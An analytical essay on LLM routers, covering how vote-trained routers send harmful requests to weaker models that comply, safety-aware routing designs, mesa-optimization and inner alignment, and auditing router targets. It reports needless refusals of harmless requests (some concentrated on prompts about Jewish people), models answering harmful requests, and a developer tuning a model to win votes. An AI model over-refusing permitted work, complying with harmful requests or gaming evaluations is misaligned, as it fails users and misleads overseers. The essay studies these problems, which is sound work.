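Votes, judge scores, answer keys and user behaviour mostly reward a router for choosing the model that gives the most helpful reply. But the best reply to some requests is a refusal. The model that writes the most polished message gives the worst answer when the user wants to trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords.

Ordinary labels can reward a model for complying with a harmful request. A voter who wanted a harmful message will prefer the model that wrote it, and an answer key has no entry for a refusal. Builders can correct the labels by giving a refusal full marks when the request is harmful. The score then measures helpfulness on ordinary requests and refusing on harmful ones, and models that are good at the first may be poor at the second. A router trained mostly on ordinary requests may still send harmful ones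 to the models that answer ordinary requests well.

Many new routers, including the one Xue and colleagues built, still predict a single score. Xue and colleagues mention safety in their survey of earlier work, but their example is a system that chooses between a small and a large guard model. Guard models check requests for danger and don't answer them.

### Where vote-trained routers send harmful requests

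*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three of RouteLLM's routers, which were trained on Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments. The routers chose between GPT-4o as the strong model and either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B as the weak one. The test included 50 plainly harmful requests and several sets of easy ones, such as sorting a list or doing arithmetic with a single operation. The easy requests were meant to be ones the weak model could answer as well as GPT-4o.

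The table gives the percentage of each kind of request that went to the strong model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | One-step maths | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| Random choice | 57 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The routers sent arithmetic and sorting tasks to the more expensive model, GPT-4o, and two of them sent harmful requests to the cheaper one, Mistral. Mistral complied with all 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o with none. The matrix factorization router sent 48 of them to Mistral, so it would have produced 48 harmful answers. Choosing between the models at random would have produced about 25.

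Kassem and colleagues used the routers' default threshold, and a different one would change these percentages. On another set of maths questions, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share sent to GPT-4o from 100 percent to zero. But changing the threshold doesn't change the order in which a router ranks requests. The matrix factorization router ranked one-step sums above nearly all the harmful requests for escalation, so no threshold would have escalated most of the harmful requests without also escalating the sums.

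The cause is unclear. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 requests sent to Mistral closely resembled training examples, which suggests that the router learned the pattern from its labels. Yet they write that the training data for harmful requests mostly favoured the strong model, which should have led the router to send such requests there. Voters may have preferred a weak model that complied over a strong one that refused. Or the router may have treated harmful requests as writing tasks, since many ask for a piece of text and it sent only 20 percent of writing to GPT-4o. Users can also manipulate routing decisions through the wording of a request.

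Sending a harmful request to the cheaper model is not always a mistake, because a cheap model can be as good at refusing as an expensive one. A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will refuse. Amazon's router for Claude models sent 10 percent of the harmful requests to the stronger model, while its router for Llama models sent 69 percent. Kassem and colleagues don't report how often the models complied, so these percentages don't show which router was safer.

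### How SCRouter separates utility from security

*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 open models by utility, meaning correct and useful answers to ordinary requests, and by security, meaning safe responses to harmful or malicious ones. A model's utility was a poor guide to its security. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model specialized in computer security, came first in security and ninth in utility, while Qwen3.5-27B came fourth in utility and ninth in security.

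The best answer length also differs between utility and security. A refusal is usually shorter than a solution to a hard problem. As the token limit for Qwen3-Coder-30B rose to about 4,000, its utility score rose from 10.4 to 79.4 percent. Its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens, where utility was 40.5 percent.

The router SCRouter chooses both a model and a token limit for each request, from 144 combinations of 12 models and 12 limits. It first uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the output of a text encoder, to estimate w(x), the probability that request x is a security request. The probe was trained on examples labelled 0 for utility and 1 for security.

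For every option, SCRouter next predicts the probability π that the answer will finish within its limit. It uses π to predict utility and security separately, each in the form

quality = π · (quality if finished) + (1 − π) · (quality if cut off)

The separation matters because a refusal is still safe if it is cut off halfway, but a solution is rarely useful. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of finishing. A maths solution that scores 0.90 for utility when finished and 0.05 when cut off has an expected utility of 0.305. A reply to a harmful request that scores 0.90 for security when finished and 0.80 when cut off has an expected security of 0.83.

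SCRouter then mixes the two predictions for each option i:

Q̂ᵢ(x) = (1 − w(x)) · Ûᵢ(x) + w(x) · Ŝᵢ(x)

Here Û is predicted utility and Ŝ is predicted security. The mixture replaces predicted quality in the usual decision rule. In an invented example with two models of equal cost, model D has a utility of 0.90 and a security of 0.50, and model E has 0.60 and 0.95. When w is 0.1, D scores 0.86 and E scores 0.635, so the router picks D. When w is 0.9, D scores 0.54 and E scores 0.915, so it picks E. The models tie when w is 0.4.

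The weight w(x) measures how likely a request is to belong to the security category, not how much damage a bad answer would do, so a request for an insulting joke can get the same weight as a request for help with a poisoning.

To train and test the router, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 38,869 requests and ran all 144 options on each. The 19,882 utility requests come from the data behind CARROT. The other 18,987 cover nine dimensions of security, including privacy, stereotypes and harmful requests. Only about 29 percent of these security requests ask for harmful content or help with cybercrime. The rest include tests of whether a model leaks personal information or correctly judges an action to be wrong.

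### Single-score routers on unfamiliar security requests

Zhang and colleagues re-ran seven existing router designs on the same data. Each design predicts a single quality score, although the data already counts safe responses to security requests as good. They then tested the routers on new requests from the training sources and on 2,753 requests from nine sources not used in training.

The score measures what share of the gap between random selection and the oracle a router closes, averaged over a range of budgets. Random selection, which picks evenly among all the options that fit the budget, scores 0, and the oracle scores 100. A router that does worse than random gets a negative score.

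| Router | Familiar utility | Familiar security | Unfamiliar utility | Unfamiliar security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (largest version) | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT (nearest neighbours) | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| CARROT (RoBERTa) | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.8 | −5.8 |
| CARROT (linear) | 34.8 | 30.4 | 27.1 | −9.1 |
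| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |
| MIRT | 32.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

On unfamiliar security requests, four of the seven single-score routers did worse than random selection, and two others barely beat it. This may be because a router that doesn't recognize a new kind of security request falls back on models that are good at ordinary questions, and those models are often not the safest.

The CARROT, NIRT and MIRT routers also had fewer options, because they choose a model but not a token limit. That can't be the whole explanation, since R2-Router had all 144 options and scored only 0.3.

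Some of the drop may come from a change in how fairness was scored. In the training data, models got credit for correctly predicting a person's income, while in the unfamiliar test they got credit for answering "unknown" when a question didn't contain enough information. A router could have learned little from the first task about which models would do well on the second.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of SCRouter to see which ones mattered. Merging the two quality predictors into one lowered the overall score from 60.9 to 49.9 on familiar sources and from 48.1 to 37.3 on unfamiliar ones. The best single-score routers reached 48.0 and 27.7, so separate predictions account for most of SCRouter's lead on familiar sources and about half of it on unfamiliar ones. Using the same weight w for every request lowered the score by about 7 points in both tests.

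SCRouter's weak point on new sources is its probe, which correctly classified 99.6 percent of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2 percent of those from new ones. SCRouter treated most of the remaining quarter as ordinary questions.

### A fixed model chosen without the test answers

A simpler way to reduce harm than using a router is to find the safest model and use it for everything. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compare safety routers with this policy and argue that the result depends on how the evaluator finds the safest model.

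Suppose model F gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the training requests and model G to 12 percent, but on the test requests the figures are 20 percent for F and 14 percent for G. An operator would have chosen F from the training figures, so the fair baseline is 20 percent. An evaluator who looks at the test answers first can choose G and report a baseline of 14 percent, but nobody could have known to choose G in advance. A router with 17 percent harmful answers on the test requests beats F but not G. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* had already proved that choosing the baseline in hindsight biases such comparisons when they measure accuracy.

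Bhatti and Vaddina used 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, with answers from 44 models. An answer counted as harmful if either of two judge models marked it as such. Their router predicts, from the words of a request, how likely each model is to give a harmful answer. It then picks the model with the lowest value of

κ · (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − κ) · (average predicted harm)

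The setting κ lies between 0 and 1, and training data determines it. If κ is 0, the router ignores the request and always picks the same model.

The requests fall into seven categories, and the router was tested on categories it had not seen in training. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers for pools of different sizes.

| Models in the pool | Honest baseline | Router | Fixed model chosen in hindsight |
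|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 6.5 |
| 44 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 0.0 |

The router did poorly compared with the model chosen in hindsight and slightly better than the honest baseline. Its average gain over the baseline was between 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points, but the median gain was zero for every pool size. In 82 to 91 percent of the tests with small pools, the router sent every request to the same model the baseline used.

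Even the average gain came almost entirely from using a better single model for every request, rather than from choosing models request by request. The share was 98.2 percent in pools of two models and 100 percent in larger pools. This is a form of routing collapse, but it was a sensible response to the training data, which usually favoured setting κ to 0.

The largest gain also depended on which judge's labels counted. With all 44 models, the gain was 3.1 points when a harmful label from either judge counted, 1.0 point with the Llama judge alone, and zero with the GPT judge alone.

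The results were much better when training and test requests came from the same categories, with the router beating even the fixed model chosen in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Given two requests, one that a model would answer harmfully and one that it wouldn't, the router identified the riskier one about 86 percent of the time. On new categories, its accuracy fell to 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A much larger text encoder raised this to 69 percent.

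Safety routing can therefore work when future harmful requests resemble past ones. It was least effective against new kinds of harm, where operators have the most reason to want protection.

### Low harm and needless refusals

Using the safest model for everything can lead to more refusals of harmless requests, and harm scores don't count these refusals. The lowest-harm model among the 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and Bhatti and Vaddina ranked it 37th of 44 for avoiding such refusals. If a parent needs to know how much ibuprofen is dangerous for a child, training a router only to minimize harm doesn't penalize it for choosing a model that won't answer.

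A model can be safe without refusing often. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. The table gives five examples from one of the paper's benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
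|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

With these averages, a target that counts only harm selects Falcon, and one that counts only needless refusals selects DeepSeek. Most operators would probably want Qwen. To express that preference, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and let v be the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one harmful answer. The expected loss per request is

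p · v · (unsafe answer rate) + (1 − p) · (needless refusal rate)

If 1 percent of requests are harmful, Qwen has the lowest loss of the five models for any v between about 1.8 and 5,400, so an operator can choose it without knowing v precisely. Below that range, DeepSeek has a lower loss than Qwen, and above it, Falcon is the best choice.

The exact limits deserve little weight. The benchmark's harmless requests are designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the models would refuse a smaller share of everyday questions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judge models often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so Qwen's 0.16 percent could easily change with a different judge.

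Averages can also hide who gets refused. On a benchmark of prompts about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 percent of harmless prompts overall but 16.3 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish. A router that sends every sensitive-sounding request to a cautious model could concentrate refusals on the same people.

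The SCRouter benchmark can't reveal this problem because it has no set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A refusal would score well on seven of the nine security dimensions under its marking rules. About half of its requests are about security, probably a far larger share than a general chatbot receives.

The probe's false alarms would matter more if security requests made up a smaller share of traffic. It misclassified 13.3 percent of ordinary requests from unfamiliar sources. If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them security requests, the probe would flag about 74 of those and 1,317 ordinary requests at the measured rates, so 95 percent of the flagged requests would be ordinary. Any harm would depend on the model that received them, since one like Qwen would answer nearly all the ordinary requests, while one like Falcon would refuse more.

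### Where SCRouter and "False Floors" conflict

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a router should decide how much safety matters for each request, and they report large gains on unfamiliar sources. Bhatti and Vaddina, whose experiments differ in several ways, conclude that routing adds little when the kinds of harm are new and that using one model is defensible.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Bhatti and Vaddina |
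|---|---|---|
| Pool | 12 open models, each with 12 token limits | 2, 3, 5 or 44 models |
| Requests | 38,869, about half of them ordinary | 393, all harmful |
| Unfamiliar requests | New sources covering the same nine security dimensions | Categories of harm absent from training |
| Main baseline | Random selection | Fixed model chosen on training data |

SCRouter's score of 47.3 on unfamiliar security requests means that it recovered almost half of the gap between random selection and the oracle. Foundation-Sec-8B, the safest model in the pool, would probably also beat random selection by a wide margin if it handled every security request. Zhang and colleagues don't include a fixed model in their main comparison, so their results don't show that SCRouter would beat Foundation-Sec-8B. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* measured the gap from the best fixed model instead, and its best usable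 router recovered only 7.5 to 14.4 percent of that gap, although on different tasks.

SCRouter has a legitimate advantage when harmful and ordinary requests are mixed. One very safe model can handle a set of only harmful requests, but when half the requests are ordinary, using Foundation-Sec-8B for everything means answering that half with the ninth-best model. *False Floors* doesn't test a router on such a mixture, so its results are evidence against choosing among models for each harmful request, but not against separating harmful requests from ordinary ones.

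The amount of training data may also matter. SCRouter learned from 13,287 security requests, and the router in *False Floors* learned from roughly 300. More examples might have helped the second router recognize new kinds of harm.

One of SCRouter's tests comes closer to the conditions in *False Floors*. Zhang and colleagues removed each of their 15 training sources in turn and tested the router on the missing one. For security, this removed the whole dimension from training. The three versions of SCRouter averaged between 50.5 and 54.9, compared with 34.7 for RADAR, the best of the older routers tested this way. This is evidence that the method can handle new kinds of request, but the average includes six sources of ordinary questions, and the scale still starts at the performance of random selection.

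A stronger baseline for both studies would be a classifier with two fixed models, both chosen on training data. The classifier would send requests it flagged as harmful to the model that best balanced avoiding harm with avoiding needless refusals, and the rest to the most useful model. ChatGPT used a similar design to route conversations that showed distress. Predicting every model's security on every request would be worthwhile only if SCRouter beat this baseline on new categories of harm without refusing more harmless requests.

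## Whether the router is an optimizer, and how its target could be checked

Training a router is an optimization process because it searches for the settings that score best on the routing target. The trained router may or may not be an optimizer itself, which affects what failures are possible and which tests could find them.

### Two senses of "optimizer"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, so a system can serve a purpose well without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Similarly, training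 optimizes image classifiers for accuracy, but the classifiers generally don't run a search of their own.

A learned system that does search has its own objective, which may differ from the one its builders trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making these two objectives match the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is making the training objective match what the builders want.

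*Selection vs Control*, an essay written in response to this definition, divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process has a set of options, evaluates them and outputs a good one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. The essay treats the 2019 definition as a kind of selection, but the essay's notion of selection is broader. It includes a simple filter that accepts some items and rejects others, although a filter optimizes only weakly because it makes a single pass.

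A router built as a classifier is an optimizer in the broad sense, because it selects by a score. It reads the request, gives each model in the pool a probability and picks the model with the highest, as an image classifier picks "cat" over "dog". It doesn't search for an action by working out the consequences.

The decision rule q̂ᵢ(x) − λ · ĉᵢ(x) is harder to classify. A program that applies it scores every model in the pool with an explicit formula and picks the highest, which fits a literal reading of the 2019 definition. But the options are fixed before the request arrives, so the router does not have to discover any. Programmers also wrote the formula, so training did not create a hidden objective. Training supplied the estimate q̂, which can be inaccurate or estimate the wrong thing. The main concern for these routers is therefore outer alignment, meaning whether votes, judge scores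 or correct answers are good proxies for what users need.

A router can generalize badly even if it doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained on mazes that all have red doors. In a maze with blue doors, it may head for red objects instead of the doors. Similarly, if all the medical questions in a router's training data came from exams, it might learn to send exam-style wording to the strong model and "can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pills?" to the weak one. SCRouter's probe had this kind of trouble when it missed about a quarter of the security requests from new sources.

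### Routers that act over several steps

A router also resembles a controller, because it commits to a model before it sees any answer. *Selection vs Control* classifies a gambler's choice among slot machines as control, since every pull brings a real win or loss as well as information. Similarly, when a router learns from live users, each choice affects a real user as well as providing information.

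Control matters more when one choice affects the next. At each step of a long agent task, Microsoft's router can calculate whether to stay with the current model. That model may still have the earlier conversation in its cache, which makes the next call cheaper and faster, so a choice at one step changes the prices at the next. But a router can compare two options at each step without planning the whole task.

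Routers trained by reinforcement learning could learn to search in the 2019 sense. Such a router might consider two plans, such as asking model A and consulting C only if A seems unsure, or asking C immediately. It would predict the result and cost of each plan and carry out the better one. Learned systems can contain such a search, and Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a learning agent that its designers built to search a tree of predicted future states. They argue that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar procedure by itself.

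xRouter had some of this freedom but settled into a simple routine, and RouteWeaver varied its approach only after its builders made it practise each one. Both results are what one would expect from learned habits, such as "use a team for requests like this". They don't rule out search, because the definition is about internal workings and the same behaviour can come from different ones.

A more informative experiment would change the models' prices and abilities, describe the changes in the router's instructions, and test whether the router puts together a sequence of calls that it never used in training. A router that only repeated learned patterns would probably make the same calls as before. If the router adapted sensibly, it would be more likely to be planning, and its builders would then have to ask what objective its plans served.

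### How much pressure a choice among models can apply

*Selection vs Control* starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, which is how small a target a process hits within the space of possibilities. Each halving of the space counts as one bit. A router that always finds the best of 32 models hits a target 1/32 the size of the space, which is 5 bits. A choice among N models counts as at most log₂ N bits.

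This is an upper limit, and a router that mostly picks a default model stays far below it. If a router sends 95 percent of requests to one of two models and 5 percent to the other, its choices can carry only about 0.29 bits of information about each request. If it has collapsed onto a single model, its choices carry none. The router still favours that model over the rest of the pool, but the selection happened once, during training.

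Selection also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose N models are equally good, and the router's estimate of each one contains independent, normally distributed noise. The highest estimate will usually belong to a model whose quality the router has overestimated. The table shows how far, on average, the chosen model's estimate exceeds its true quality, in standard deviations of the noise.

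| Number of options, N | Maximum bits per choice | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 34 (pool of the Prompt-to-Leaderboard router) | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 144 (SCRouter's combinations of model and token limit) | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

If ten models are each right 80 percent of the time and the noise in the router's predictions has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest predicted accuracy averages about 88 percent. Users lose nothing, because the models are equally good. But an operator who required 85 percent accuracy and relied on the router's predictions would wrongly believe the service met the requirement.

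Models usually differ in quality, and the router's errors then matter more. Let s_q be the standard deviation of true quality across the pool and s_e that of the errors. If both are normal and unrelated, the part of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

s_q² / (s_q² + s_e²)

Half the advantage is real when the two are equal, and a fifth is real when the errors vary twice as much as quality does. In both cases, picking the highest score beats picking at random, but by less than the difference in scores.

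Selection does worse than chance only if the errors favour the weaker models strongly enough. Under the same normal assumption, this happens when the correlation between quality and error is below −s_q/s_e. If the errors vary twice as much as quality, the threshold is −0.5. A pool could fall below this threshold if the models voters like most are also the least accurate, as in the example where a style advantage outweighed a 15-point accuracy deficit.

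### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Picking from 16 answers applies up to 4 bits of selection, the same as a router picking from 16 models. But in best-of-n sampling, the reward model scores finished answers. If one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model badly overrates, sampling a thousand answers has a good chance of finding it. A router chooses before any answer exists, so it can exploit only errors it can predict from the request.

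The number of samples can also grow for as long as someone pays for more, while a pool grows only when someone adds a model. Going from 34 models to 1,000 would add less than 5 bits. Training a language model on a reward allows much more freedom than choosing among samples or models, because the trained model can produce kinds of answers that no existing model gives.

Even a few bits of selection can make results worse if the score used to choose is a poor measure of quality. Picking the highest-reward answer from Zooter's six models amounts to at most 2.6 bits, yet on tests with checkable answers it did 5.6 points worse than always using WizardLM.

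A router's errors also recur, whereas an unusually bad answer in best-of-n sampling affects one user. If a router has learned that people like model B's answers about medicines, it will send the next ten thousand such questions to B.

### The case for reviewing routers separately

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but a router's users get answers from a mixture of models. Suppose half the questions on a test are medical. Model F gets 10 percent of the medical questions wrong and all the others right, while model G gets all the medical questions right and 10 percent of the others wrong. Each model has an overall error rate of 5 percent. A router that sends medical questions to F and the rest to G has an error rate of 10 percent. Sending medical questions to G and the rest to F would reduce it to zero.

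A router can make a mixture worse than random routing would. One of the vote-trained routers that Kassem and colleagues tested sent nearly all harmful requests to the model that complied with them. The weak models in that test were small and from an older generation, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is today.

The next step in the argument, that a router's errors cluster by topic instead of scattering evenly, also has support. Garg and Sagtani's judge model misjudged the value of a larger model in opposite directions on general knowledge and medicine, and most of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested chose models largely by subject. Neither group traced a topic-wide labelling error through to the answers real users received, so the full chain remains an inference.

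The third step concerns the companies that make the models, which have a reason to raise whatever score a router uses because a higher score brings more traffic. The effect on prices is already visible. Mills reports that average token costs fell sharply after a peak in mid-May 2026 because the leading labs cut prices to win back market share. In August, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight or open-source. OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. These rankings include models that customers chose by hand.

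Price cuts help users, but the worry is that developers will also tune their models' answers to suit a router. Mills describes competition on price, not this kind of tuning. The worry rests on an analogy with leaderboards, since Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to win votes on LMArena.

If developers did respond this way, the limit of log₂ N bits would no longer describe the total pressure. *Selection vs Control* uses evolution to show that a single filter is weak but repeated selection is powerful. A router would favour the models that score well, developers would train the next generation to score better, and the router would choose again from the new pool. A company could also test many private versions of a model before release. Picking the best of 27, the number Meta tested before Llama 4, adds at most 4.8 bits before any router evaluates the model.

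### The case that testing the models is enough

A router only chooses which model answers, so every reply comes from a model that someone could have tested already. On any single request, the mixture can't do worse than the worst model in the pool. If every model has an error rate below 5 percent on medical questions and on all other requests, the router in the example with F and G can't reach a 10 percent error rate. On this view, the remedy is to report model tests by topic, and a separate review of the router would add nothing.

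The argument holds for topics that the tests cover separately, if errors are spread evenly within each topic. Suppose a model is wrong on 4 percent of medical questions overall but on 40 percent of those about drug interactions. It passes the medical test, but a router could still send it most of the interaction questions. Settling the dispute therefore depends partly on whether tests can divide requests as finely as routers do. Testing every model on hundreds of small topics would take a lot of work, but testing models on the topics one router actually sends them may take less.

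Today's routers also have little power to misuse. No one has documented a router making plans of its own, and the best commercial routers have not beaten a random choice between two well-chosen models. This is a good reason not to treat routers as dangerous agents, but a weaker reason to leave them unchecked, because a router can be bad at predicting which questions are hard and still send each subject to the same model very consistently.

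Some developers want more say over routers for practical reasons. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Eisele welcomes automatic selection for routine work but wants to see and influence the choice, especially when an investigation gets stuck. He would judge a router by what it costs to reach a change he can accept, since repeated corrections can use up the savings from a cheaper model. He is asking for visibility and control over a tool, which is a more modest demand than a safety review.

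### Writing the target down

To check a router's target, an auditor needs a statement of what the router should do that is more specific than "choose the best model for each request." A testable statement might require that answers to medication questions be correct almost as often as the strong model's, and that the router minimize cost on other requests. It should also identify the labels used in training, so that the auditor knows which evidence would only repeat them.

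Tran, Paracha and colleagues (2025), in *Arch-Router*, built a router whose target is readable by design. A user writes policies in ordinary language, each describing a subject (such as finance) or an action (such as summarizing), and assigns a model to each policy. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters then matches every request to a policy:

request → policy → model

Only the first arrow involves a learned prediction. The second is a list that anyone can inspect, and a user can replace a model by editing one line without retraining the router. Tran and colleagues at Katanemo Labs argue that when quality is subjective, users should judge it themselves instead of relying on a predicted score.

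The router was trained on about 43,000 examples from conversations written by language models, some with abrupt changes of topic and misleading policies. On four public datasets, its overall score for matching the right policy, an average of three measures, was 93.17 percent, compared with 92.79 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it ran more than 28 times faster. It matched 96.05 percent of individual turns but got every turn right in only 88.48 percent of conversations. It failed most often on the first turn of a stretch with one intended policy, and if it got that turn right, it rarely made a mistake later in the stretch.

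These scores measure whether the router followed the policies, not whether users got better answers. If someone assigns medication questions to model B because its answers are reassuring, a perfect Arch-Router will send all of them to B. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a poor assignment leads to poor results even when the routing is accurate. When policies overlap, the choice between them is arbitrary, as with a question about a non-disclosure agreement that fits both "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents". A policy for a whole subject also cannot separate its easy questions from its hard ones.

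According to InfoQ, the classifier in Cloudflare's Auto Router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. The policies leave out stakes, meaning how much a mistake would matter, unless a user writes them in. Scoring stakes separately is a step towards the weight w(x) that an operator needs to give a drug question more protection than a chess puzzle.

Cloudflare's overall benchmark result, ten points below Claude Opus 5.5, can't show whether the stakes score works. Suppose a tenth of requests have high stakes. The ten-point gap could come from a loss of about 11 points on the other requests and none on the high-stakes ones, or from a loss of fewer than 7 points on the other requests and 40 on the high-stakes ones. To show that a stakes score works, a builder has to report results for the two groups separately.

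Stakes are also hard to judge from a single message. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how reliable the stakes score remains over a long agent session. "Yes, go ahead" looks trivial, but it may authorize an agent to delete a customer database. Microsoft's router reads the conversation so far and the descriptions of the available tools before it ranks models, so it may be able to detect the danger, but testing is needed to show whether it does so reliably.

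### Testing on outcomes the router did not learn from

The test should use a different kind of outcome from the router's training labels, so that it doesn't repeat their biases. For a router trained on votes or judge scores, that could be an answer key or an expert's verdict. For a router trained on correct answers, it could be whether people finished the task they came with.

The baseline should also isolate what the router contributes. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* tests the company's own routers on three Gemini models of increasing price. It compares them with a shuffled control that costs the same and serves the same purpose as a random router. The router that uses the meaning of a request did significantly better than the control, but the one that scores complexity with fixed rules did not.

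At savings of about 58 percent, the meaning-based router got 82 of 90 exact-match answers right and the rule-based router got 71. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the difference is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10. The meaning-based router also won 46.8 percent of its comparisons with the most expensive model, while the rule-based router won 41.5 percent. Agreement between two different measures is better evidence than either result alone, but both results come from a vendor's test of its own products.

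A test large enough to measure a router's overall performance can be too small to measure its performance on rare requests. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports savings across 272,876 production requests, but its separate evaluation on live traffic judged only 143 turns. The router matched or beat the current model on 88.1 percent of them. The margin of error is about 5 points, which is adequate for an overall average. But if 5 percent of the turns had high stakes, the sample would include only about seven. Even if the router had handled all seven well, its true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 35 percent.

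Users and auditors also need to know which model answered. Microsoft's router names the model in every response, so a developer can see which model handled each step of an agent's work. Disclosure also helps people investigating complaints find out whether bad medical answers came mostly from one model. But it can distort ratings if people expect more from a model with a newer name. Eisele raises this possibility, citing a study in which 48 people used functionally identical pairs of technologies presented as old and new. Graders in an audit should therefore not see the model names.

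### An audit of 600 medication questions

Suppose an operator's router was trained on votes and chooses between models B and C from the ibuprofen example. The operator's written target allows accuracy on medication questions to be at most 2 percentage points lower than if C answered them all. C is the baseline because the operator picked it as the safest choice before seeing any test answers. The figures below are invented.

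The first decision is how many questions to check. The auditor expects the router to send about 40 percent of medication questions to B. On those, the auditor guesses that only C will be right 12 percent of the time and only B 2 percent of the time. Across all medication questions, the shares become 4.8 and 0.8 percent, for an expected loss d of 0.04. The number of questions needed for a margin of error m is

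n = 1.96² · (0.048 + 0.008 − d²) / m²

For a margin of 2 points, n is about 520, and the auditor chooses 600 to allow for a wrong guess. Separate samples for the router and C would need about 1,240 questions each. Testing both on the same questions takes fewer because differences in difficulty cancel out.

If medication questions are 2 percent of requests with checkable answers, a random sample of 600 such requests would contain only about twelve, so the auditor draws 600 medication questions and 600 other factual questions from logs that the router never trained on. Both models answer every question. Graders mark each answer right or wrong without knowing which model wrote it, and pharmacists grade the medication answers.

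| | Medication questions | Other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 600 | 600 |
| Sent to B | 240 | 540 |
| Sent to B, and only C was right | 29 | 5 |
| Sent to B, and only B was right | 5 | 3 |
| Net correct answers lost | 24 | 2 |
| Loss compared with always using C | 4.0 ± 1.9 points | 0.3 ± 0.9 points |

The router fails the target on medication questions, since even the low end of the range, a loss of 2.1 points, exceeds the 2-point limit. On other factual questions it stays well within the limit and saves money on nine requests out of ten. The two losses average about 0.4 points when weighted by share of traffic, so the router would have passed a test of overall accuracy.

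The same answers help test whether the router chose badly or B is just weaker on this topic. Over all 600 medication questions, C was right on 570 and B on 528, a gap of 7 points, so sending a random 40 percent to B would lose 2.8 points on average. The router lost 4.0, which suggests that it sends B the questions B handles worst. But the difference of 1.2 points has a margin of error of about 1.4, so the auditor can't rule out chance. The operator can act without settling this, because sending all medication questions to C would meet the target immediately.

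The grading is feasible. To check the 2-point limit, pharmacists need to mark answers to only the 240 questions that went to B, because the router and the baseline give the same answer to every other question. Marking two answers per question, at three minutes each, would take 24 hours. Comparing the router with random routing requires marking all 1,200 answers, which would take 60 hours.

Measuring how often the router gives rare but dangerous answers takes a larger sample. If none of its 600 answers were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 questions with no dangerous answers.

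The result also applies only to the pool and settings the auditor tested. Microsoft added 18 models to its router between August and November 2026. After a change that large, the operator would need to repeat the audit, but it could reuse the questions and C's marks if C had not changed.
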